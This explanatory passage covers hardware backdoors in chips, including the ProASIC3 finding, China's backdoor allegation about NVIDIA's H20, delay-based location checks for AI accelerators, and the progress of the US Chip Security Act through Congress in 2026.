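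Fully independent chips are hard to find. NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs have different designers, but TSMC manufactures both. Comparing their outputs is a reasonable defence against a dishonest supplier of a circuit block used in one of the designs, but a weaker defence against someone inside TSMC who could alter both chips.

### Alleged and documented cases

The best-documented suspected backdoor in a commercial chip is in the ProASIC3, an FPGA that the American company Microsemi sold for military and other uses. Skorobogatov and Woods reported in *Breakthrough Silicon Scanning Discovers Backdoor in Military Chip* (2012) that the chip had undocumented functions locked with a secret key. They extracted the key by measuring the chip's power use, and with it they could bypass protections meant to stop anyone from reading or changing the customer's circuit.

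Microsemi denied that it had designed any feature to bypass its customers' security. It said the chip had an internal facility for factory testing and failure analysis, which was disabled in the chips it shipped. Some news reports blamed China, though the researchers had not. The experiment is good evidence of a hidden way into the chip but doesn't show malicious intent. A forgotten or badly protected test function can be as useful to an attacker as a deliberate backdoor.

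The best-known backdoor allegation about an AI accelerator concerns the H20, a GPU that NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoor risks in the chip. The regulator referred to American proposals for tracking exported chips and claimed that US experts had called NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technology mature. Its announcement did not identify a suspicious circuit or include any measurements or test results.

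NVIDIA denied the allegation. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote a few days later that NVIDIA's GPUs have no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and that adding them would create weaknesses for hackers to exploit. The denial is weak evidence, because a manufacturer would probably deny such an allegation even if it were true. The lack of technical findings is stronger evidence against the allegation, because Chinese laboratories had plenty of H20s to examine.

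No one has publicly confirmed a hardware Trojan in an AI accelerator. This is only weak evidence that none exist, because a well-made Trojan is hard to find and no one has published an inspection of every cell in a large GPU.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

The American proposals concern a location check that the manufacturer would disclose, so buyers could study it before deciding whether to buy the chip. A Trojan, by contrast, depends on the owner not knowing about it. Attackers could still exploit a flaw in the location check, so it needs the same scrutiny as any other security feature.

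One kind of location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a server at a known location. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a signed answer arrives after five milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away, because that time includes the trip in both directions. A smuggler can delay the answer but can't make it arrive sooner. However, anyone who extracted the secret key that signs the answer could respond from an approved location on behalf of a smuggled chip. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, reports that developers have demonstrated delay-based checks with NVIDIA H100s, which suggests the checks don't require a new circuit.

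The US Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require checks against chip smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). That version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include software, firmware, hardware and physical measures such as periodic inspections. The Commerce Department would have one year to require such a mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. Rehman objects that a company could move smuggled chips before a scheduled inspection.

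The chip industry and the bill's supporters disagree about whether the checks are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including NVIDIA, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). If Foster's account is right, NVIDIA could build a location check, but that isn't evidence that the H20 secretly contained one. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, argues that these checks protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. That depends on what the chip transmits, because a reply that shows only the chip's distance reveals far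 less than a report on the owner's work.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December 2026. The Business Times reported on 9 December, in *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), that the House version includes the Chip Security Act and two other measures on chip exports, and that Congress was on track to pass them within days. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) wrote in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote that week. If the law follows the March version and the Commerce Department chooses inspections, exporters could comply without changing their chips.
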